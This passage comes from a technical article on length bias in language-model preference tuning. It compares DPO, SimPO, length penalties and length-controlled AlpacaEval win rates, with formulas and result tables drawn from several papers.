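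As policies moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. The length penalty did not prevent the fall in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, so training could evidently exploit something other than length. The penalty gave higher length-corrected win rates than standard DPO, but lower raw win rates among policies that had stayed close to the reference model.

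### SimPO's average token

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, changed the score itself. Their implicit reward is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, multiplied by a constant:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

There is no reference model in this formula, and $\beta$ only sets the scale of the reward. The loss also asks the chosen answer to win by a target margin $\gamma$:

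$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Part of the motivation was a mismatch between training and generation. A model generates text without the reference model, choosing words roughly by their average log-probability. After DPO training, the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability in almost half the training pairs that the DPO reward ranked correctly. Dropping the reference model also cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%.

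Dividing by length matters because log-probabilities are negative, so every token lowers the sum. If the tokens of a 300-token answer average −1.0 and those of a 200-token answer average −1.2, the shorter answer has the higher sum (−240 against −300) even though the longer one has the higher average.

A score that favours short answers can train a policy to write long ones, because training concentrates on the pairs that the score ranks wrongly. With the sum as the reward, $\beta = 0.1$ and no margin, the pair above has a weight of 0.998 if annotators chose the 300-token answer and 0.002 if they chose the 200-token one, so the policy learns almost nothing from the short winner. If the long answer won, the policy has to raise that answer's average log-probability from −1.0 to above −0.8 to rank the pair correctly, assuming the other answer's log-probability doesn't change. With the average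 as the reward and $\beta = 2$, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60 respectively, so neither case dominates.

When Meng and colleagues trained SimPO without dividing the log-probability by answer length, the policy wrote long, repetitive text. It also gave the chosen answer a lower average log-probability than the rejected one when the chosen answer was shorter. With the division, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability whatever the difference in length.

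DPO reduces this problem by subtracting the reference model's log-probability. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every answer scores zero regardless of length. But the score is still a sum over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 300-token answer gains 3 points before multiplication by $\beta$ and a 200-token answer gains 2.

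### What each correction leaves in place

A length penalty counteracts a preference for length, whether it comes from the annotators or from training, while dividing by length corrects the way an answer's probability depends on its number of tokens. If annotators like long answers, SimPO has no term to counteract that preference, and it will learn to make the kind of text found in long answers more probable. The technical report for *Limite 1B* (2026), a small language model, justifies a length-normalised DPO loss by noting that a summed reward partly reflects length rather than quality, and states that the division removes this bias. The division does remove the bias that comes from summing over tokens, but the annotators' bias remains in the labels.

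Penalising length and dividing by length can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. Suppose both answers have an implicit reward of −3, but one is 100 tokens long and the other is 300. A penalty ranks the longer answer lower, whereas division ranks it higher, because its reward per token is −0.01 and the shorter answer's is −0.03.

Meng and colleagues tested how far SimPO had removed the dependence on length by measuring the rank correlation between average log-probability and length on held-out answers. It was 0.82 for SimPO without dividing by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO, close to the value for the SFT model. Yet in three of their four set-ups, SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's, by up to 26% on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, the difference was only about 5%. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not fully reflect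 the length of a policy's answers. It is based on the probabilities the policy assigns to existing answers, while the length of a new answer depends on when the policy stops.

A replication by another group, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), got different results. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, they tuned the base and chat versions of three models on UltraFeedback. The table gives the mean length, in tokens, of the answers to AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with their own method, LD-DPO, in the last column.

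| | SFT model | DPO | Length-regularised DPO | SimPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 | 266 | 198 | 246 | 208 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 471 | 449 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 194 | 144 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 326 | 393 | 318 | 374 | 308 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 | 204 | 168 | 181 | 155 |
| Qwen2 7B, chat | 373 | 437 | 365 | 430 | 356 |

SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's but longer than the SFT model's in all six cases. These included the Llama 3 base model, on which Meng and colleagues had found SimPO's answers longer than DPO's. SimPO removed between 11% and 74% of the length that DPO had added, roughly what one would expect from a method that corrects how the objective handles length but not the annotators' preference for longer answers.

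The length penalty overshot, making answers shorter than the SFT model's in five of the six cases. MT-Bench scores were also lower than DPO's in five of six, with the largest drop, from 6.73 to 6.16, for the Qwen2 base model. MT-Bench does not adjust for length, so its judge may have given answers lower scores simply because they were shorter. Liu and colleagues also used one setting throughout, $\alpha = 0.05$ with $\beta = 0.1$, which cuts an answer's probability by about 39% per extra token. A smaller penalty might have done better.

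LD-DPO counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter answer in the pair, then multiplies each later token's log-probability by a weight $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\kappa = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, while $\kappa = 0$ removes everything after the shorter answer's length. For the 300-token and 200-token answers above, $\kappa = 0.5$ counts the last 100 tokens of the longer one at half weight.

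The best weights were 0.3 for Llama 2, 0.5 for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Qwen2 in the chat versions, and somewhat lower in the base versions. On Llama 3, scores fell when $\kappa$ dropped below 0.5, so the surplus tokens apparently contained some of what annotators had valued. LD-DPO scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench in all six cases, by 0.07 to 0.24 points. But Liu and colleagues tried ten weights for their own method and only one setting each for length-regularised DPO and SimPO, so the table is weak evidence about which method is best.

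### Normalising with and without a reference model

SimPO changes several things at once, which makes it hard to credit any gain to length normalisation. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, took the components of about ten DPO variants apart and added them to DPO one at a time. Their length-normalised DPO divides the usual implicit reward by length and keeps the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN\text{-}DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\Big)\Big]$$

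Of the six components Zhao and colleagues tried individually on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, length normalisation helped most, and it shortened answers by about 10%. Removing it from their final recipe also lowered scores the most. Adding SimPO's margin to ordinary DPO lowered scores. They conclude that the margin works in SimPO because it replaces the missing reference model. Subtracting the margin, a constant $\gamma$, is equivalent to using an imaginary reference model that gives every chosen answer the same per-token advantage over the rejected one. A mixture of this imaginary model and the real one did better than either alone. These results all come from one model and one benchmark.

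Length normalisation has not improved results in every test. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that adding it to a DPO variant that weights tokens unequally clearly lowered results on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper attributes this to the policy maximising the average reward per token at the expense of the total. It also points out that dividing by length shrinks the effective $\beta$. For a 200-token answer, the $\beta$ of 5 in *Limite 1B* is equivalent to 0.025 on DPO's usual scale, so a comparison is fair only if $\beta$ is chosen well for each loss.

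Several recent projects have nevertheless adopted length normalisation while keeping the reference model. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of such losses, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which compares preference datasets, uses length-normalised DPO for all its models.

SimPO drops the reference model and has no KL penalty. Meng and colleagues found that its policies still stayed reasonably close to the SFT model, which they attribute to low learning rates, varied data and the robustness of the models. They warn that without such a penalty a policy could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

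Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, traced SimPO back to a reinforcement learning objective to see when this might happen. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. The same steps that lead to DPO then give a reward proportional to $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, with no reference model. This is SimPO's reward before the division by length. Neither the division nor SimPO's margin follows from the derivation. Meng and colleagues added both because they worked, and Çağatan and Akgün argue that the division is necessary because using raw log-probabilities leads to severe length exploitation.

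They then used the entropy bonus in online reinforcement learning, where the policy is rewarded for answers it generates during training. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, and divided the bonus by length so that the policy could not increase it just by writing longer summaries. At a learning rate that suited the KL penalty, every policy with the entropy bonus over-optimised. At lower rates, the smallest model improved on its SFT model, but it did about as well with the bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its SFT model. The researchers ran each setting only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

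The proposed explanation is that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, while an entropy bonus gives a larger reward to answers that are less probable under the policy. SimPO avoids this problem because it trains on a fixed set of answers and its margin limits how it separates them. In a DPO run on the smallest model, the reference model's contribution to the loss stayed within a narrow range, so a constant margin might replace it. This reasoning depends on the answers being fixed, so it may not hold for a version of SimPO that trains on new answers it generates.

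## How much of the gain remains at equal length

A judge that favours longer answers cannot show whether a correction to training has worked. Singhal and colleagues therefore compared rewards among answers of similar length. Most later work instead adjusts the judge's win rate, using a method from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) that estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

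### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 instructions. The evaluated model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, then gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{|y_m| - |y_b|}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

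Here $m$ is the model, $b$ the baseline and $s$ the standard deviation of the differences in length. The model term $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and $\phi$ measures how closely the verdicts follow length. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction, $\gamma_x$, and how much that difficulty affects this model. Because tanh levels off, an answer that is three standard deviations longer than the baseline's gets barely more credit for length than one that is two standard deviations longer.

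The length-controlled win rate drops the middle term and averages what is left:

$$\mathrm{LC} = 100\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)\big]$$

Suppose the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 0.6, the instruction term is zero and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.6 × tanh(1), or about 0.46. The terms sum to 0.06, which gives the model a 51% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 40%.

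The regression learns $\phi$ from how the verdicts vary across one model's answers, so if a model writes more where it knows more, some of its quality will look like an effect of length. Dubois and colleagues tested an extreme case by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A weak penalty on $\phi$ lowered the controlled rate to 12.2% and hardly changed the scores of ordinary models.

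"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its length control by asking models to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Depending on the request, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the control and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Claude 2.1's ranged from 9.2% to 24.4% before and still from 18.2% to 30.3% after, though some of the remaining gap may reflect quality, since a request for brevity may also remove useful content. The control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07, 38 models).

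Several preference-tuned open models lost ranks under the new score. A Mistral model tuned with DPO, another tuned with KTO (a related direct method) and a preference-tuned Yi-34B each fell eight places. Their average answer lengths ranged from 2,195 to 2,616 characters, compared with 2,049 for the baseline. A version of GPT-4 whose answers averaged 1,140 characters rose 20 places.

### Gains with and without the control

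Meng and colleagues report both win rates for DPO, length-regularised DPO and SimPO in four set-ups. In the two base set-ups, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on example answers, then preference-tuned them on UltraFeedback. In the two instruct set-ups, they started from the developers' chat models, sampled five answers per prompt, and used a small reward model, PairRM, to pick the best and worst. The chat models may already have gone through preference tuning, in which case the gains in these set-ups come from a further round.

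The table gives the starting model's scores in per cent and the gains over it in percentage points, raw first and controlled second.

| | Starting model | DPO | Length-regularised DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 6.2 / 8.4 | +6.3 / +6.7 | +6.6 / +9.0 | +14.6 / +13.1 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 14.7 / 17.1 | +10.2 / +9.7 | +9.8 / +10.2 | +20.1 / +15.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 4.6 / 6.2 | +10.9 / +12.0 | +9.8 / +11.4 | +15.7 / +15.8 |
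| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 25.3 / 26.0 | +12.6 / +14.3 | +12.5 / +15.1 | +15.2 / +18.7 |

All twelve length-controlled gains are far larger than the sampling error of about one point in each win rate, and nine exceed the corresponding raw gain. Length was therefore not the main reason GPT-4 Turbo preferred the tuned answers.

Adding a length penalty to DPO made little difference. Length-regularised DPO scored between 0.6 points below and 2.3 points above tuned DPO on the controlled win rate, and most of these differences are within the noise. SimPO's lead over DPO was larger, at 3.8 to 6.4 points. Part of this lead may come from a wider search, since Meng and colleagues tried twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO and only three values of $\beta$ for DPO, then reported the best result for each. But they also tried twelve combinations for length-regularised DPO, and it still scored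 below SimPO.

Relabelling the Llama 3 instruct data with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, removed SimPO's lead over DPO in raw win rate, and both reached 47.5%. SimPO still led in length-controlled win rate, with 53.7% against 48.2%. That whole lead comes from the adjustment for length, because SimPO's answers were shorter, at 1,777 characters against DPO's 2,000.

SimPO also beat DPO in all four original set-ups on Arena-Hard, which has no length control. It scored 16.6% against 10.4% on Mistral base, 21.0% against 16.3% on Mistral instruct and 23.4% against 15.9% on Llama 3 base. On Llama 3 instruct, the scores were 33.8% and 32.6%, and their 95% intervals overlapped. CPO, another direct method, beat SimPO on Arena-Hard in the Mistral instruct set-up, but its answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's. In the same set-up on AlpacaEval 2, CPO trailed SimPO by 6 points in raw win rate and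 8 points in length-controlled win rate.

SimPO's gains depend heavily on dividing by length. Without the division, its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% on Mistral base and from 32.1% to 19.1% on Mistral instruct, below DPO in both cases. Removing the target margin instead lowered the rates less, to 16.8% and 30.9%. On Mistral instruct, the AlpacaEval answers became slightly shorter without the division, so extra length cannot explain the whole loss, and the text itself must have been worse.

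Dividing DPO's reward by length raised its length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% on Mistral base but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% on Mistral instruct. Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to the preference pairs, which had a strong length bias in the base set-up. In the instruct set-up, chosen and rejected answers were about equally long.

Their highest-scoring model was Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B, tuned with SimPO on ArmoRM's labels. Tuning raised its raw win rate from 38.1% to 65.9% and its length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 72.4%.

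### Why the difference is not the share due to length

Dividing the controlled gain by the raw gain does not give the share of the improvement that survived, because the result can exceed 100%. It is 77% for Gemma, which gained 21.3 points controlled and 27.8 raw, and 123% for SimPO on Llama 3 instruct.

The control adjusts for the difference in length between a model's answers and the baseline's, not for the length that tuning added. Gemma's answers averaged 1,571 characters before tuning, almost 500 fewer than those of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, so the control raised its starting score by 13 points. After tuning they averaged 1,833 characters, and the control added only 6.5 points. A baseline with shorter answers would have changed both corrections.

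Subtracting the length-controlled gain from the raw gain does not isolate the effect of length, because the same change inside the logistic function moves the win rate more near 50% than near zero. Suppose a model's length term is −0.5 both before and after tuning, while its model term rises from −1 to 0. Its raw win rate rises from 18% to 38%, a gain of about 20 points. With the length term set to zero, its win rate rises from 27% to 50%, a gain of about 23 points. The two gains differ even though tuning did not change length. The regression also fits a separate $\phi$ for each model, so two models with equally long answers can receive different length corrections.

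For the same reasons, a controlled score above the raw one is poor evidence that a method does not exploit length. Meng and colleagues write that SimPO's controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, and take this as a sign of minimal length exploitation. This is not true of Mistral instruct, where they report 32.1% controlled and 34.8% raw. On Mistral base the controlled score is higher, but SimPO had doubled the average answer length from 914 to 1,868 characters. The control still raised SimPO's score because GPT-4 Turbo's answers were even longer.

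### Checks outside the judge

Gemma rose from 36th to 25th place in Chatbot Arena's human voting after SimPO tuning, which made it the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters in September 2024. Meng and colleagues had used only automated scores during development, so the votes were a fair test. But voters may also like longer answers, and Gemma's had grown by 17% on AlpacaEval 2. The gain also looks more modest in the Arena ranking than on AlpacaEval 2. Arena voters preferred two dozen other models to the tuned Gemma, even though its length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2 was 17 points above that of GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version.

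Benchmarks with fixed answers gave mixed results. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, SimPO improved on the starting model in all four set-ups, by 2 to 14 points. On GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, it did worse than the starting model in all four. Its largest drop was on Llama 3 instruct, from 68.7% to 50.7%. DPO and length-regularised DPO fell further on that model, to 49.8% and 43.9%, so large drops are not specific to SimPO, and a length penalty did not prevent them.

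A lower learning rate avoided most of the drop in maths score. In a separate test on Llama 3 instruct with ArmoRM's labels, the released SimPO model raised the length-controlled win rate from 26.0% to 53.7%, but its maths score fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. At half the learning rate, the win rate still reached 44.6% and the maths score was 77.0%. Gemma's maths score did not fall. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers also recovered some of the maths performance, but it cut the win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

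### Wanted information and unwanted style

Equal length may be the wrong standard if longer answers contain something users want. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) split the win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability is independent of length and covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic content. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer and depends on length. Their controlled experiments indicate that length affects judges through information mass.

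If judges prefer longer answers because they contain more information, dropping the length term removes credit for useful detail as well as padding, and the length-controlled gain is too low for any model that has learned to explain more. But information can't fully explain the preference, because in the repeated-list test of Zheng and colleagues, two of three judges usually preferred the padded answer even though it contained nothing new. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their score assumes answers should be compared at equal length.

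Hu and colleagues propose AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer from the same length interval. Because the judge compares real answers of similar length, the result does not depend on a regression's prediction. But AdapAlpaca still does not reward a model for writing a longer answer when the question needs one.

The length-controlled score can also be too high, because it doesn't correct for the judge's other preferences. Meng and colleagues praise SimPO's answers for their structure and formatting. When asked what language people in Argentina speak, their tuned Llama 3 chat model added a numbered list on dialect, slang and pronunciation. A judge that favors lists would score that answer higher even at equal length.

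Reward models easily learn formatting biases. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, added misleading pairs to a training set, so that the label favoured a bold version of an otherwise identical answer in 0.7% of all pairs and a version formatted as a list in 1.4%. An ordinary reward model trained on these data preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

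Dubois and colleagues note that their regression can include terms for other features, but someone has to identify and measure each one first. Until then, a policy that replaces padding with formatting (a case of reward bias substitution) would still show a gain after controlling for length.

### Controlled results since 2025

Newer corrections to the reward have produced larger controlled gains. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) subtracted a fitted length curve from the reward. They tested this method by tuning two chat models with DPO, using the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts as preference pairs. The table shows controlled win rates in per cent, with average answer length in characters in brackets. FsfairX and GRM are the two reward models.

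| | Before DPO | Original reward | Length penalty | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 23.9 (1,967) | 41.8 (2,404) | 50.0 (1,989) | 51.4 (1,867) |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 23.9 (1,967) | 41.0 (2,438) | 48.4 (1,996) | 50.5 (1,858) |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 47.0 (1,521) | 62.8 (2,365) | 67.5 (1,491) | 69.5 (1,798) |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 47.0 (1,521) | 63.2 (2,106) | 66.3 (1,426) | 70.5 (1,780) |

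Tuning with the original rewards lengthened answers by 22% to 55%, but 16 to 18 points of gain remained after controlling for length. Calibrating the rewards added another 7 to 10 points. A plain penalty of 0.001 per character achieved 3 to 8 of those points, so a simple method can provide much of the benefit. Tuning also lowered the average score on eight capability benchmarks in every case, by 1.8 to 8.4 points with the original rewards and by 0.8 to 5.4 points with the calibrated ones.

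Li and colleagues reduce the reward model's length bias during training. They train a small classifier to predict, from the difference between two answers' internal features, whether the chosen answer is the longer one, while training the reward model to produce features that make this prediction as hard as possible. The correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.53 to 0.47, but the effect on policies was larger. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tuned with PPO on the debiased reward, had a raw win rate of 31.3% and a length-controlled win rate of 19.7%. With the open-source Skywork reward model, the figures were 29.4% and 13.2%.

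On a weaker starting model, Skywork had the higher raw win rate (10.2% against 9.5%), but the debiased reward had the higher length-controlled win rate (5.5% against 3.9%). Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and a difference of 1.6 points at such low win rates could be chance. They also give no AlpacaEval scores for the untuned models, so these figures compare the two reward models but don't show how much of the gain from either remains after controlling for length.

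Their DPO experiment shows that preference tuning may produce no gain to preserve. They tuned the same Llama 3.1 model on a dataset meant to make answers sound more human, then compared it with the untuned model on Arena-Hard. Plain DPO won 44.1% of the time, length-regularised DPO 46.6%, and DPO with their own correction 49.1%. Both corrections raised the win rate, but none of the three tuned models beat the untuned one.

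The most recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained Qwen3-4B with 16 answers per prompt. In this kind of training, an answer's advantage is the amount by which its reward exceeds the group's average. The policy becomes more likely to give answers with a positive advantage and less likely to give the others. If length enters the reward, it can turn a positive advantage negative. Their method, QGLAS, computes the advantage $A_i$ from quality alone and adds length afterwards:

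$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda_g h_i$$

The bonus $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1. It is positive only for answers that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of such answers. The weight $\lambda_g$ shrinks when the good answers in a group differ clearly in quality, so brevity counts most when they are similar in quality.

| Qwen3-4B | Untuned | Quality reward only | QGLAS | GR³ (length in the reward) |
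|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 20.5 | 32.0 | 32.3 | 29.2 |
| IFBench | 29.2 | 26.9 | 26.0 | 25.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 15.6 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 17.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 16.5 | 48.2 | 50.5 | 45.5 |
| Mean tokens per response | 3,792 | 4,207 | 2,845 | 2,824 |

QGLAS kept the whole average gain, and its responses were a third shorter than those from quality-only training and a quarter shorter than the untuned model's. GR³, which divides the reward by a factor that grows with length, kept about three quarters of the gain. Over three training runs, QGLAS averaged 32.28 ± 0.57 and quality-only training averaged 32.04 ± 0.47. These ranges overlap, so QGLAS matched quality-only training but did not demonstrably beat it. QGLAS did beat GR³ in all three runs. On a larger model, GLM-4.7-Flash, QGLAS kept 98% of the gain and GR³ kept 70%, with one run each.

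Weng and colleagues did not use the length-controlled win rate, and their token counts include the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, so some of the saving may come from reasoning rather than from the answers that the judge, GPT-4.1, compared. Creative writing accounts for about nine tenths of the gain. On IFBench, which checks by rule whether a response follows precise instructions, training on quality alone lowered the score even without length control. When the researchers replaced the reward model with a language model that graded answers against a rubric, the IFBench score rose to 33.1 with quality alone and 33.4 with QGLAS, and QGLAS still shortened responses by 28%.
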